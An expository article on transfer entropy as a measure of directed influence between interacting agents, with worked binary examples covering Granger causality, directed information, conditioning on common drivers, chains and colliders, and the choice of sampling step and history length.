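# Transfer entropy for inferring influence between interacting agents

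## What transfer entropy measures

Transfer entropy is a statistic for finding direction in the relationship between two things that change over time. It measures, in bits, how much the past of one (the source) improves predictions of the next state of the other (the target), compared with predictions from the target's past alone. The physicist Thomas Schreiber named it and gave its standard definition in *Measuring Information Transfer* (2000).

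People usually use transfer entropy when they have a step-by-step record of what several agents did and want to know who influences whom. The agents might be fish in a tank, members of a team, or programs learning to play against one another. Amblard and Michel (2012), in *The relation between Granger causality and directed information theory*, describe the same problem for genes, brain regions and economic variables. *Quantifying Influence and Information Transfer in a Modified Vicsek Model* (2025) simulates flocking with one influencer and one follower, and measures transfer entropy from the influencer's current heading to the follower's heading a moment later. In AI research, according to *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), uses of transfer entropy include inferring influence between the units of a recurrent neural network and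 detecting which of two data streams leads.

### Entropy and mutual information, with coins

The entropy of a random variable $X$ is the average uncertainty about its value before anyone has looked:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability of the value $x$, and the sum runs over all possible values. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.469 bits, because its flips are easier to predict. The entropy of anything with two outcomes depends on a single probability $p$ and is usually written as the binary entropy $h(p)$, so $h(0.5) = 1$ and $h(0.1) = 0.469$. The base of the logarithm sets the unit. Base 2 gives bits, and the natural logarithm gives nats (Sepúveda Fontaine and Amigó, 2025, *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning*). One nat is about 1.44 bits.

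Conditional entropy, $H(X \mid Y)$, is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains, on average, for someone who knows $Y$. Mutual information is the size of the drop:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

Suppose someone flips a fair coin behind a screen and a friend calls out the result, getting it wrong one time in four. The uncertainty about the coin is 1 bit before the call and $h(0.25) = 0.811$ bits after it, so the call carries 0.189 bits of information about the coin. *JIDT* (Lizier, 2014), the paper that introduced an open-source toolkit for these measures, describes mutual information as the number of bits saved in describing $x$ to a receiver who already has $y$.

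Conditional mutual information asks the same question of someone who already knows a third thing, $Z$:

$$I(X;Y \mid Z) = H(X \mid Z) - H(X \mid Y,Z)$$

Conditioning on a third variable can lower or raise the mutual information between two others. If two friends watch the same fair coin flip and each write down the result, their notes share 1 bit. Given the coin's result, the conditional mutual information is zero, because someone who saw the coin learns nothing more about one note by reading the other. If two fair coins are instead flipped separately and $Z$ records only whether they match, the coins share no information. But given $Z$, either coin's result determines the other's, so the conditional mutual information is 1 bit.

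### Why correlation and a time lag are not enough

Correlation and mutual information are symmetric in $X$ and $Y$, so neither has a direction. One way to introduce direction is to add a delay and compute $I(Y_n; X_{n+1})$, the information that $Y$ at time step $n$ gives about $X$ one step later. Analysts used this quantity, called time-delayed mutual information, for years as a measure of information flow.

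Two simple agents are enough to break it. Each chooses 0 or 1 at every step. The leader repeats its last choice nine times in ten, switches otherwise, and ignores the follower. The follower copies, without error, whatever the leader did one step earlier. From leader to follower the time-delayed mutual information is 1 bit, which seems fair. From follower to leader it is 0.320 bits, although the follower has no effect on the leader whatsoever. The follower's current choice is simply the leader's previous one, and since the leader is a creature of habit, old news about it still predicts what it will do next. (The follower's choice now and the leader's choice next differ 18% of the time, and $1 - h(0.18) = 0.320$.)

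Schreiber gave a starker example, a chain of 100 sites that each follow a simple nonlinear equation (the Ulam map), with influence running only one way along the chain. At a coupling strength of about 0.18, the chain settles into a pattern that alternates in both space and time. The time-delayed mutual information between neighbouring sites is then 1 bit, which correctly measures what they share, but no information is moving between them. *Modes of Information Flow* (2018) describes the fault as mixing up intrinsic dependence, which comes from the source alone, with dependence that the target's own past shares.

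### Schreiber's definition

The cure is to give the target's own past first claim. Schreiber started from the hypothesis that the source makes no difference: for anyone who knows the target's recent states, the odds on its next state stay the same whatever the source has been doing. Transfer entropy measures how wrong that hypothesis is. It has three equivalent forms, a difference of conditional entropies, a conditional mutual information and an expected log-ratio:

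$$T_{Y \to X} = H\big(X_{n+1} \mid X_n^{(k)}\big) - H\big(X_{n+1} \mid X_n^{(k)}, Y_n^{(l)}\big)$$

$$T_{Y \to X} = I\big(X_{n+1};\, Y_n^{(l)} \mid X_n^{(k)}\big)$$

$$T_{Y \to X} = \sum p\big(x_{n+1}, x_n^{(k)}, y_n^{(l)}\big)\, \log_2 \frac{p\big(x_{n+1} \mid x_n^{(k)}, y_n^{(l)}\big)}{p\big(x_{n+1} \mid x_n^{(k)}\big)}$$

$Y$ is the source, $X$ is the target, and the arrow shows the direction being tested. The subscript $n$ counts time steps, so $X_{n+1}$ is the target's next state. The target's history, $X_n^{(k)}$, is its last $k$ states up to and including the present one, and the source's history, $Y_n^{(l)}$, is its last $l$ states. Capital letters denote variables, and lowercase letters denote their values. The sum runs over every combination of next state, target history and source history. Schreiber suggested $l = k$ or $l = 1$, and usually preferred $l = 1$ because it takes less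 computation. Choosing the target's history length $k$ requires more care, because if it is too small, some of the target's own memory is mistaken for influence from the source.

The entropy form is the easiest to put into words. It is the uncertainty about the target's next move minus the uncertainty left when one also knows what the source has done. The conditional form is time-delayed mutual information with the target's past held fixed. The log-ratio form compares two forecasts of the same event, one made with the source and one without. Schreiber arrived at the measure this way and interpreted it as the extra bits per step that a coder uses by wrongly assuming the source is irrelevant.

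With both history lengths set to 1, transfer entropy correctly identifies the direction of influence between the leader and follower. It is 0.469 bits from leader to follower and 0 from follower to leader. The second value is 0 because the follower's last choice is a copy of the leader's second-to-last choice, so an analyst who already has the leader's last choice learns nothing more from it about the leader's next one.

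The transfer entropy is 0.469 bits rather than 1 bit, even though the follower copies perfectly, because the follower's own past already gives 0.531 bits about its next choice. *Directional information transfer between interacting Brownian particles* (2026) divides uncertainty about the target's next state into the part resolved by the target's own past, the incoming transfer entropy, and a remainder that neither explains. For the follower, these are 0.531, 0.469 and 0 bits, which add up to 1 bit. Transfer entropy is therefore a poor gauge of how strongly one agent is tied to another. If the leader never switched, the follower would still copy it faithfully, but the transfer entropy would be zero. Transfer entropy measures improvement in prediction, and Lizier warns against treating it as the size of a causal effect.

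Holding the target's past fixed can reveal influence as well as remove false signs of it. In another of Schreiber's chains, built from a different equation (the tent map) with each site reduced to 0 or 1, the upstream site shifts the odds on its neighbour's next value in opposite directions depending on whether the neighbour is now at 0 or 1. If an analyst ignores the neighbour's current value, the shifts cancel exactly and time-delayed mutual information is zero, as in the example of the two matching coins. Transfer entropy is positive, and for weak coupling it grows with the square of the coupling strength.

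Schreiber also applied transfer entropy to real data from a sleeping patient with apnoea, whose heart rate and breathing were sampled twice a second. Time-delayed mutual information was nearly the same in both directions. Transfer entropy was larger from heart to breath over a wide range of measurement scales, which fits the observation that the patient breathed in bursts when the heart rate crossed some threshold. He added that both signals might be responding to a common external trigger. Analysts address this possibility by also conditioning on the pasts of other processes.

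### A noisy copy, step by step

Now suppose the source is a fair coin flipped at each step, and the target copies the source's previous value with a 10% chance of error. Both history lengths are 1.

The target's own past is useless here, because its present value reflects an earlier flip that has no bearing on the latest one. So $H(X_{n+1} \mid X_n) = 1$ bit. An observer who also has the source's last value can predict the target correctly nine times in ten, which leaves $h(0.1) = 0.469$ bits. The transfer entropy from source to target is therefore

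$$T_{Y \to X} = 1 - h(0.1) = 0.531 \text{ bits}$$

In the other direction, $T_{X \to Y} = 0$, because a fair coin's next flip has 1 bit of uncertainty with or without the target's record. If the target made no errors, the forward value would be 1 bit. The JIDT toolkit includes this error-free case as a first exercise, using 100 random binary values and a shifted copy. One bit is also the maximum for any target with two states. *Local information transfer as a spatiotemporal filter for complex systems* (Lizier, Prokopenko and Zomaya, 2008) gives the general limit as $\log_2 b$ bits for a target with $b$ possible states.

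The log-ratio form gives the same 0.531 bits by a longer road:

| Source's last value | Target's next value | Share of steps | Probability without the source | Probability with the source | Log-ratio, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 45% | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.848 |
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 0.5 | 0.1 | −2.322 |
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 0.5 | 0.1 | −2.322 |
| 1 | 1 | 45% | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.848 |

Correct copies make up 90% of the steps and errors 10%, and $0.9 \times 0.848 - 0.1 \times 2.322 = 0.531$.

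### Values at single moments

The last column of the table is a measure in its own right. Lizier and colleagues noticed that the average over all possible combinations is the same thing as an average over the observed time steps, so each step has its own value, the local transfer entropy:

$$t_{Y \to X}(n+1) = \log_2 \frac{p\big(x_{n+1} \mid x_n^{(k)}, y_n^{(l)}\big)}{p\big(x_{n+1} \mid x_n^{(k)}\big)}$$

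A plot of local transfer entropy over time shows when influence occurred, while ordinary transfer entropy gives one number for the whole record. Lizier and colleagues applied the local measure to cellular automata, grids of cells that update by a fixed local rule, and found the highest values in the small patterns that travel across the grid. Researchers had long suspected that these patterns carried the information, but nobody had measured it.

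Local values can be negative. In the noisy copy, one step in ten has a value of −2.322 bits because, for example, the source's last value pointed to a 0 and the target produced a 1. The source was misleading on that step, and an observer who ignored it would have given the actual outcome a higher probability. Lizier compares this to rain on a day that was forecast to be dry. The average cannot be negative, because the forecast that draws on both pasts uses the true probabilities for each combination of them, so over many steps it cannot do worse than a forecast made from the target's past alone. Local values can also exceed the ceiling on the average. If the target's own past gave the next state a probability of 0.05 and the source raised that to 0.9, the local value would be 4.17 bits, even with a two-state target.

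### Granger causality

The idea of testing influence through prediction is older than transfer entropy. Amblard and Michel trace it to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who proposed in 1956 that one signal causes another if its past improves the other's prediction. One of his examples was the 9 a.m. temperature in Boston and in Albany: if weather moves from west to east, Albany should help to predict Boston more than Boston helps to predict Albany. The econometrician Clive Granger turned the proposal into a procedure. Fit one linear regression that predicts the target from its own past, fit a second that adds the source's past, and compare the variance of the errors. The standard Granger statistic is the natural logarithm of the ratio:

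$$F_{Y \to X} = \ln \frac{\text{error variance without the source}}{\text{error variance with the source}}$$

Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, proved that the Granger statistic is twice the transfer entropy in nats, $F_{Y \to X} = 2\,T_{Y \to X}$, when all the variables are jointly Gaussian (every weighted sum of them follows a bell curve). The entropy of a Gaussian variable is a constant plus half the logarithm of its variance. Subtracting one conditional entropy from another cancels the constant and leaves half the logarithm of the variance ratio. If adding the source halves the error variance, the Granger statistic is $\ln 2 = 0.693$ and the transfer entropy is 0.347 nats, or half a bit. For Gaussian processes, *Local Granger Causality* (2020) derives a version of the Granger statistic for each time step,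 and these values average to the ordinary statistic.

Transfer entropy can detect nonlinear effects that linear regression misses. In the two-valued tent-map chain, for example, transfer entropy detects the influence and a linear regression does not. People often justify transfer entropy on these grounds, but the justification doesn't apply to Gaussian data, which contain no nonlinear effects, and there the regression is much easier to run.

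They also share a limitation, the one the leader and follower displayed. Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava (2026), in *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy*, worked it out exactly for a linear system in which one variable drives another. Let $R$ be the size of the target's next-step response to a typical fluctuation in the source, squared and divided by the variance of the noise in the target. With one past value of each variable, Gaussian transfer entropy in bits is

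$$T_{Y \to X} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\big[1 + R\,(1-\rho^2)\big]$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between source and target at the same step. With $R = 3$ and no correlation, that gives 1 bit. With a correlation of 0.8 the response is exactly as strong, but the transfer entropy falls to 0.53 bits, because the target's present state already gives away much of what the source is doing. In brain scans of ten people at rest, Cattafesta and colleagues found that a Granger measure (the proportional rise in error variance when the source is left out) came out 39.4% below the response measure for this reason. So a low value between two closely synchronised agents is weak evidence that neither responds to the other.

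### Directed information

A close relative comes from communication engineering. In 1990 James Massey was studying channels with feedback, where the receiver's output affects what the sender transmits next, and found that ordinary mutual information gave the wrong account of them. His replacement, directed information, adds up over a record of $N$ steps what the source's history up to and including the present gives about the target's present state:

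$$I(Y^N \to X^N) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} I\big(Y^i;\, X_i \mid X^{i-1}\big)$$

$Y^i$ means all the source's values from step 1 to step $i$, and $X^{i-1}$ means all the target's values before step $i$. Transfer entropy uses the source's values only up to step $i-1$, and it is a rate per step instead of a running total. Amblard and Michel show that for stationary processes (those whose statistics do not change over time), with histories long enough to capture the whole past, directed information per step equals transfer entropy plus a term for instantaneous exchange, the dependence between the two agents within a single time step.

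The extra term matters when agents react faster than they are recorded. If the noisy copier responds to the coin within the same time step, transfer entropy is zero in both directions, because no past flip helps to predict the next one. Directed information is 0.531 bits per step in both directions, because the instantaneous term is symmetric. It therefore detects the dependence that transfer entropy misses, but does not show which agent is the copier.

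## Conditioning on the other agents' pasts

With three or more agents, computing transfer entropy for every ordered pair and drawing an arrow wherever the value is above zero usually gives too many arrows. Suppose a leader moves at random and five followers copy it with occasional errors, the first after one step, the second after two, and so on. There are five true links, one from the leader to each follower. But each follower's move also helps predict what every slower follower is about to do, so a pairwise analysis that tries all the lags finds ten more links. These are spurious, because the followers don't influence one another.

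Wollstadt, Meyer and Wibral (2015), in *A Graph Algorithmic Approach to Separate Direct from Indirect Neural Interactions*, trace spurious links to either a common driver that influences both agents or what they call a cascade, in which influence passes through one or more mediators. Their example of a cascade comes from a turtle's brain, kept alive outside the body with the eyes attached, while a light flashed at random. Transfer entropy was significant from the light to the retina, from the retina to the optic tectum (a visual area of the midbrain), and from the light to the tectum, although the light could reach the tectum only through the eye. The delay on this third link matched the sum of the other two delays to within 5%.

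### Conditional, complete and collective forms

The remedy is to do for the other agents what transfer entropy already does for the target's own past. To test whether $Y$ influences $X$ when there is also a record of a third agent, $Z$, add $Z$'s last $m$ states to both sides of the comparison:

$$T_{Y \to X \mid Z} = H\big(X_{n+1} \mid X_n^{(k)}, Z_n^{(m)}\big) - H\big(X_{n+1} \mid X_n^{(k)}, Y_n^{(l)}, Z_n^{(m)}\big)$$

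$$T_{Y \to X \mid Z} = I\big(X_{n+1};\, Y_n^{(l)} \mid X_n^{(k)}, Z_n^{(m)}\big)$$

Conditional transfer entropy conditions on the past of another agent, $Z$, which can also stand for several agents at once. The version for a single pair, with no other agent in the calculation, is called apparent transfer entropy. The past variables that an analyst actually conditions on make up the conditioning set. Sun, Taylor and Bollt (2014) call the conditional measure causation entropy in *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy*, and their definition also allows the analyst to leave out the target's own past. *Information Flows?* (2015) says the main improvement over apparent transfer entropy is that the conditional measure can determine whether a dependency is indirect.

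Lizier and colleagues reserve the term complete transfer entropy for a conditioning set that contains every other causal source of the target:

$$T^{c}_{Y \to X} = I\big(X_{n+1};\, Y_n^{(l)} \mid X_n^{(k)}, V_n\big)$$

$V_n$ is the joint state, at step $n$, of all the agents other than $X$ and $Y$ that directly influence $X$. The calculation is the same as for the ordinary conditional form, so whether a value is complete depends on facts about the system. *On the Practical Estimation and Interpretation of Rényi Transfer Entropy* (2026) advises treating any value with incomplete conditioning or the wrong history lengths as only apparent.

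The collective form treats a group of agents as one source. For a group of $G$ sources,

$$T_{\{Y_1,\dots,Y_G\} \to X} = I\big(X_{n+1};\, Y_{1,n}^{(l)}, \dots, Y_{G,n}^{(l)} \mid X_n^{(k)}\big)$$

This is the improvement in prediction from knowing all their pasts together. Lizier, Flecker and Williams (2013), in *Towards a Synergy-based Approach to Measuring Information Modification*, use the chain rule for mutual information to split such a total into steps. For two sources it gives

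$$T_{\{Y_1,Y_2\} \to X} = T_{Y_1 \to X} + T_{Y_2 \to X \mid Y_1}$$

Taking the sources in either order gives the same total, but each source's share may vary greatly with the order.

Like any conditional mutual information, the conditional value can be higher than the apparent one as well as lower. Sun and colleagues give the example of a target that adds up two fair coins, showing 0, 1 or 2. One coin alone gives half a bit about the sum. For someone who already knows the other coin, it gives a full bit. (In an exclusive-or interaction, where the target shows only whether the two coins differ, each apparent value is zero.)

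The same thing happens in less tidy systems. In *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, Lizier and Prokopenko (2008) measured transfer from each cell to its right-hand neighbour in rule 54, a deterministic cellular automaton. The average was 0.080 bits in the apparent form and 0.193 bits in the complete form. Local values, which measure transfer at a single moment, change too. According to *A framework for the local information dynamics of distributed computation* (2008), an apparent local value in a deterministic system can be negative only when another source is influencing the target at that moment. Complete local values in such a system are never negative, because a source cannot be misleading when all the other inputs are known.

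### A common driver

Let $D$ be a fair coin, flipped at every step. Agent $A$ copies $D$ one step later with a 10% chance of error, and agent $B$ copies $D$ two steps later without error. $A$ and $B$ do not influence each other.

At step $n$, $A$ shows a noisy version of $D_{n-1}$, and at step $n+1$, $B$ shows $D_{n-1}$ exactly. $A$'s present state therefore carries information about $B$'s next state, and the apparent transfer entropy from $A$ to $B$ is 0.531 bits, the same as for a real noisy copy of a coin.

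Once the analyst conditions on $D_{n-1}$, the driver's value two steps before the value to be predicted, $B$'s next state is certain, so $A$ has no uncertainty left to reduce and the conditional transfer entropy is 0. If the analyst conditions only on $D_n$, the value one step back, the result stays at 0.531 bits, the same as if the driver were left out, because that flip has not yet affected $B$.

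The false arrow points from $A$ to $B$ because $A$ responds sooner. If the delays were equal, a fair-coin driver would produce no false arrow. But most real drivers have some memory, which can produce a false arrow in each direction even when the delays are equal. Suppose $D$ repeats its last value nine times in ten, and $A$ and $B$ both copy it one step later, with independent errors 10% of the time. With history lengths of 1, the apparent transfer entropy is 0.050 bits in each direction. Each agent's last state is a noisy reading of the driver's earlier state, so the two readings together predict either agent's next state better than its own last state does. An analyst with only these two records could easily mistake this for mutual influence. Conditioning on $D_n$ brings both values to zero.

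The drawback of conditioning is that it can also lower the transfer entropy of a true link, as it does for the link from $D$ to $B$ in the original example. The apparent transfer entropy of this link is 1 bit, because $D$ completely determines $B$'s next state. $A$'s last value already provides 0.531 bits about that state, so conditioning on $A$ leaves only 0.469 bits for $D$. By the chain rule, the collective transfer entropy from $A$ and $D$ is 1 bit in either order, which is $1 + 0$ with $D$ first and $0.531 + 0.469$ with $A$ first.

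If $A$ copied $D$ perfectly, the transfer entropy from $D$ to $B$ given $A$ and from $A$ to $B$ given $D$ would both be zero. An analyst who conditioned each link on the other agent would conclude that neither agent influences $B$, even though their pasts together determine every move $B$ makes.

Complete transfer entropy avoids this. $A$ is not a cause of $B$, so it is left out of the conditioning set, and the complete transfer entropy from $D$ to $B$ stays at 1 bit. But computing it requires knowing $B$'s causes, which are usually what the analysis is meant to find. The natural fallback is to condition on the joint past, meaning the recorded pasts of the target and of every agent except the source.

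Sun and colleagues proved that if the conditioning set contains all of the target's direct causes, the conditional transfer entropy from every agent outside the set is exactly zero, so there are no spurious links. Their theorem covers stationary systems in which the next state depends only on the present one, though a longer memory can be handled by treating several past steps as one enlarged state. To guarantee that no true link is missed, one must also assume that each direct cause makes an observable difference whatever else the analyst conditions on. A perfect copy of the driver breaks that assumption. When every relevant agent is on record, a positive conditional value is therefore good evidence of a direct link, while a zero is weaker evidence that there isn't one.

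Conditioning on every other agent's past requires a lot of data when the group is large. Ten agents with two states each have 1,024 joint states at a single step, and many of them will appear rarely or never in a short record. Practical methods therefore search for a smaller conditioning set.

### A chain

In the second pattern, $X$ is a fair coin, $Z$ copies $X$ one step later with a 10% chance of error, and $Y$ copies $Z$ one step after that, also with a 10% chance of error. ($X$ is now the source and $Y$ the target.) $Y$ differs from the original flip when exactly one of the two copies goes wrong, which happens $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 18\%$ of the time. With a source lag of two steps, the apparent transfer entropy is

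$$T_{X \to Y} = 1 - h(0.18) = 0.320 \text{ bits}$$

The transfer entropy from $X$ to $Y$ is 0 when conditioned on $Z$'s last state, because everything $Y$ receives from $X$ passes through $Z$. With a source lag of one step, it is 0 even without conditioning, because $X$'s latest flip has not yet reached $Y$.

A pairwise analysis draws the same picture for this chain as for the common driver. In both there are three arrows, two with a lag of one step and one with a lag of two:

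| System | Link | Source lag | Apparent, bits | Given the third agent's past, bits | Direct influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common driver | $D \to A$ | 1 | 0.531 | 0.531 | Yes |
| Common driver | $D \to B$ | 2 | 1 | 0.469 | Yes |
| Common driver | $A \to B$ | 1 | 0.531 | 0 | No |
| Chain | $X \to Z$ | 1 | 0.531 | 0.531 | Yes |
| Chain | $Z \to Y$ | 1 | 0.531 | 0.211 | Yes |
| Chain | $X \to Y$ | 2 | 0.320 | 0 | No |

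Wollstadt and colleagues describe this triangle as the simplest arrangement that could contain either kind of spurious link. The long arrow could result from a cascade, or the arrow between the two later agents could result from a common driver, but at most one is spurious. Matching delays are enough to make the triangle suspect, as they were for the turtle, and conditioning then shows which arrow to remove. It also lowers the transfer entropy of true links, as before. $Z$ to $Y$ falls from 0.531 to 0.211 bits because $X$'s past already gives 0.320 bits about what $Y$ will do.

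### When to leave a mediator out

The zero from $X$ to $Y$ is correct for direct influence, but it misses the indirect influence $X$ has on $Y$. Elvira (2026), in *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems*, distinguishes a common driver from a chain by what would happen under an intervention. With a common driver, changing one of the driven agents does not change the other. In a chain, changing the first agent changes the last, so the effect is real and the only mistake is to read it as direct.

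Suppose a manager instructs a deputy, who instructs the staff. Conditioning on the deputy's instructions removes the influence the manager has through the deputy. Someone mapping who talks directly to whom should therefore condition on those instructions, but a company that wants to know how replacing the manager would affect the staff's work should not.

One agent can be both a driver and a mediator at different moments. The deputy may have prompted both the manager's request and the staff's response, and then also passed on the request. A common driver must act before the source and a mediator after it, so an analyst who wants total influence can condition on the other agents' states up to the moment of the source value and leave out anything later. In the common-driver example, this rule keeps $D_{n-1}$, the value that removes the false link. In the chain, where the source value is $X_{n-1}$,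 it excludes $Z_n$ and leaves the 0.320 bits intact.

Conditioning can add information as well as remove it, so the apparent value minus the conditional value does not always measure the mediated share. It does in the chain, where all 0.320 bits pass through $Z$, but in rule 54 the difference is negative.

### When conditioning creates a dependence

Conditioning can also produce a link where a pairwise analysis correctly finds none. *Re-examining Granger Causality with Causal Bayesian Networks and Reichenbachs Principles* (2025) describes the basic case, in which two independent agents both influence a third, making it a collider. Conditioning on what the third agent did makes the first two dependent, because once the outcome is known, evidence against one cause is evidence for the other.

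If the record is fine-grained enough, conditioning only on the past rules out the simplest collider, because nothing in the past can be an effect of the target's next move. *Quantifying information transfer and mediation along causal pathways in complex systems* (2015) points out that with coarse sampling, causes and their common effect can fall within the same time step. If an analyst then looks for influence within a single step and conditions on the third agent's state at that step, they may find a spurious link.

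Hidden causes can create the same problem entirely in the past. Suppose two unrecorded signals each appear with probability one half at every step, independently of each other. Agent $P$ acts one step after the first signal, and agent $Q$ acts two steps after the second. Agent $M$ sounds an alarm one step after either signal, or both. $P$ and $Q$ are independent, so the apparent transfer entropy from $P$ to $Q$ is correctly 0.

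Conditioning on the alarm changes that. If the alarm has just sounded and $P$ did nothing, the second signal must have set it off, so $Q$ is certain to act next. The alarm sounds on three steps in four. On those steps, the uncertainty about $Q$'s next move is $h(1/3) = 0.9183$ bits without $P$ and averages 0.6667 bits with $P$. On the remaining steps there is no uncertainty, so

$$T_{P \to Q \mid M} = 0.75 \times (0.9183 - 0.6667) = 0.189 \text{ bits}$$

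An analyst would have good reason to include $M$, because its state is related to $P$'s at the same step and its apparent transfer entropy to $Q$ is 0.311 bits. Yet $M$ influences neither $P$ nor $Q$. *Paradoxical Collider Effect in the Analysis of Non-Communicable Disease Epidemiological Data* (2018) warns of the same problem in medical studies, where a common cause is traditionally identified as a variable that is associated with both exposure and outcome and does not lie on the path between them. A collider can also fit that description.

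Statisticians have argued about how much this matters. Donald Rubin and Paul Rosenbaum advised adjusting for variables measured before a treatment, and Judea Pearl replied that even this can introduce bias when a variable has the alarm's structure. *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?* (2014) cites simulations in which the bias was small in many realistic settings. In the two worked examples, including the alarm also caused less error, producing 0.189 bits of false influence, compared with 0.531 from omitting the driver. If nobody can tell whether an agent is a common driver or an alarm, leaving it out is probably riskier. *Re-examining Granger Causality* proposes accepting a link only when the pairwise and the conditional analysis both find it. That rule rejects the false link in the common-driver, chain and alarm examples, but it also rejects any real influence that appears only under conditioning.

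### Drivers that nobody recorded

Conditioning can account only for agents in the record. If we delete $D$ from the common-driver example, one of the remaining series looks like a fair coin and the other matches it one step later nine times in ten. A real fair coin and an agent that noisily copies it would produce every possible pair of sequences with the same probability as the common driver does. So no statistic computed from $A$ and $B$ alone can distinguish a common driver from direct copying, however much data we have.

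An unrecorded driver therefore leaves a spurious link that remains after conditioning on all the other recorded agents. In Elvira's example, heart rate and blood pressure are recorded but breathing, which drives both, is not, and this omission can make the two appear to influence each other. Methods such as conditional Granger causality assume that the record contains all the relevant drivers, an assumption known as causal sufficiency.

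A poorly recorded driver is a milder form of the same problem. Suppose the log of $D$ is wrong 10% of the time, independently of $A$'s own errors. Conditioning on the logged value then reduces the false link from $A$ to $B$ by only part of its size, from 0.531 bits to 0.211, because $A$ and the log are separate noisy readings of the same flip and each carries some information about it that the other lacks. More data will only make the remaining link look more certain.

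One partial remedy is to repeat the analysis on the record played backwards and see how the inferred direction changes. *Validity of time reversal for testing Granger causality* (2015) tested this on simulated signals with no causal connection. Standard Granger causality reported false links in all three scenarios, including one with a hidden common cause, and time reversal could not rule out the hidden cause either. Elvira names two search methods, tsFCI and LPCMCI, that do not assume causal sufficiency. They can mark a dependence as possibly due to a hidden common cause, but they do not recover the hidden process or its links.

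The missing common driver can be training time rather than another agent, since two programs that never interact can both change their behaviour steadily as they train. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* found, using independently generated series, that conditioning on the target's own past does not account for this shared trend.

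## Choosing the time step, history length and lag

Computing transfer entropy requires choosing a time step, a history length for the target, one for the source, a source lag, and the lags at which to condition on other agents. Different choices can make an inferred influence appear or disappear in the same data. It helps to make these choices in the order listed, because the time step sets the unit for all the others, and a search for the source lag means little until the target's history length is right.

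### The time step

In the chain from the previous section, $X$ is a fair coin, $Z$ copies $X$ one step later and $Y$ copies $Z$ one step after that, each with a 10% chance of error. If the recorder saves only every second step, each recorded value of $Y$ copies an unrecorded value of $Z$, and each recorded value of $Z$ copies an unrecorded value of $X$, so both true links have a transfer entropy of zero. But a recorded value of $X$ still reaches $Y$ two steps later, which is now one recorded step. The analyst therefore finds only the indirect influence of $X$ on $Y$, at 0.320 bits, and conditioning on $Z$'s recorded past does not lower this value.

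Recording less often reduces transfer entropy less when the source has memory. In the first section's example, the leader repeats its last choice nine times in ten and the follower copies it one step later. Recording every second step lowers the transfer entropy from leader to follower from 0.469 to 0.211 bits, and recording every third step lowers it to 0.122. Some remains because the leader's recorded choice usually matches the unrecorded one that the follower copied. The transfer entropy from follower to leader stays at zero.

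Weber, Florin and colleagues (2017), in *The influence of filtering and downsampling on the estimation of transfer entropy*, tested downsampling on simulated brain signals. In their linear network, two of the three direct links had a delay of 4 samples and the third had a delay of 8. Keeping every second sample had little effect on detection of the direct links. Keeping every sixth lost 67% of them, the share with the shorter delay, and keeping every tenth lost them all. The number of samples after downsampling was always the same, so a shortage of data does not explain the losses. Weber and colleagues advise downsampling only by a factor smaller than the shortest expected delay.

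No choice of lag will help if the agents react within a single recorded step, as the copier did to the coin.

A very short step also causes problems, because neighbouring samples are nearly identical and a history needs many more of them to cover the same stretch of time. In *Empirical Discovery of Multi-Scale Transfer of Information in Dynamical Systems*, Curtis and Bollt (2025) kept one sample in twenty from a simulation of turbulent waves, so that a search over 50 steps, about the most they could compute, covered 200 units of time. As a result, their analysis could not resolve any delay shorter than the new step of 4 units.

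The size of a transfer entropy also depends on the time step. Wollstadt, Sellers and colleagues measured transfer entropy between two brain areas in ferrets and noted that their values would change with the sampling interval (*Breakdown of local information processing may underlie isoflurane anesthesia effects*, 2016). Values are comparable only between records with the same time step.

### Too short a target history

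The most serious mistake is to condition on too little of the target's past. Suppose $X$ repeats its value from two steps earlier with a 10% chance of error, and $Y$ copies $X$ one step later without error. $Y$ has no influence on $X$.

Conditioning on only one past value of $X$ gives a transfer entropy of 0.531 bits from $Y$ to $X$, because the next value of $X$ tends to repeat $X_{n-1}$, and $Y_n$ is a perfect copy of $X_{n-1}$. Adding $X_{n-1}$ to the condition reduces this transfer entropy to zero. Conditioning on two past values of $Y$ instead of one also reduces the transfer entropy of the true link, from $X$ to $Y$, from 1 bit to 0.469, because those two values already contain some of the information that $X$ provides.

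| Past values of the target | $Y \to X$, bits | $X \to Y$, bits | Information $X$'s past gives about its next value, bits | Typical error in predicting $X$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.531 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.469 | 0.531 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.469 | 0.531 | 0.3 |

This mistake is usually called under-embedding, because "embedding" means representing a system's state by several of its past values. More data does not help, because the 0.531 bits are real information, even though they don't measure influence.

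A long feedback loop has the same effect in a less obvious way. In *Measuring Information-Transfer Delays*, Wibral, Pampu and colleagues (2013) simulated one chaotic system driving another, where the driver also received its own output back after a long delay. Using histories too short to span the loop, they found significant transfer entropy from the driven system to the driver, because the driven system held a copy of the signal that was about to return. The false peaks were higher and more numerous when the loop's delay was longer than the delay between the systems. In principle, a long enough target history removes them all, but it may require an impractical number of values.

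### Criteria for the target's history

The physicists Mario Ragwitz and Holger Kantz proposed choosing the history that best predicts the target's next value. Their criterion tests pairs of settings, a number of past values $k$ and a spacing $\tau$ between them, so that the history is $(x_n, x_{n-\tau}, \dots, x_{n-(k-1)\tau})$. For each moment in the record, it finds the other moments with the most similar histories and averages what came next:

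$$\hat{x}_{n+1} = \frac{1}{|U_n|}\sum_{m \in U_n} x_{m+1}$$

$U_n$ is the set of similar moments, often the four nearest. The chosen $k$ and $\tau$ minimize the root mean squared difference between $\hat{x}_{n+1}$ and the real $x_{n+1}$. In the example above, with many similar moments to average, one past value gives an error of 0.5, no better than always guessing one half. Two past values give an error of 0.3, and adding a third doesn't reduce it further.

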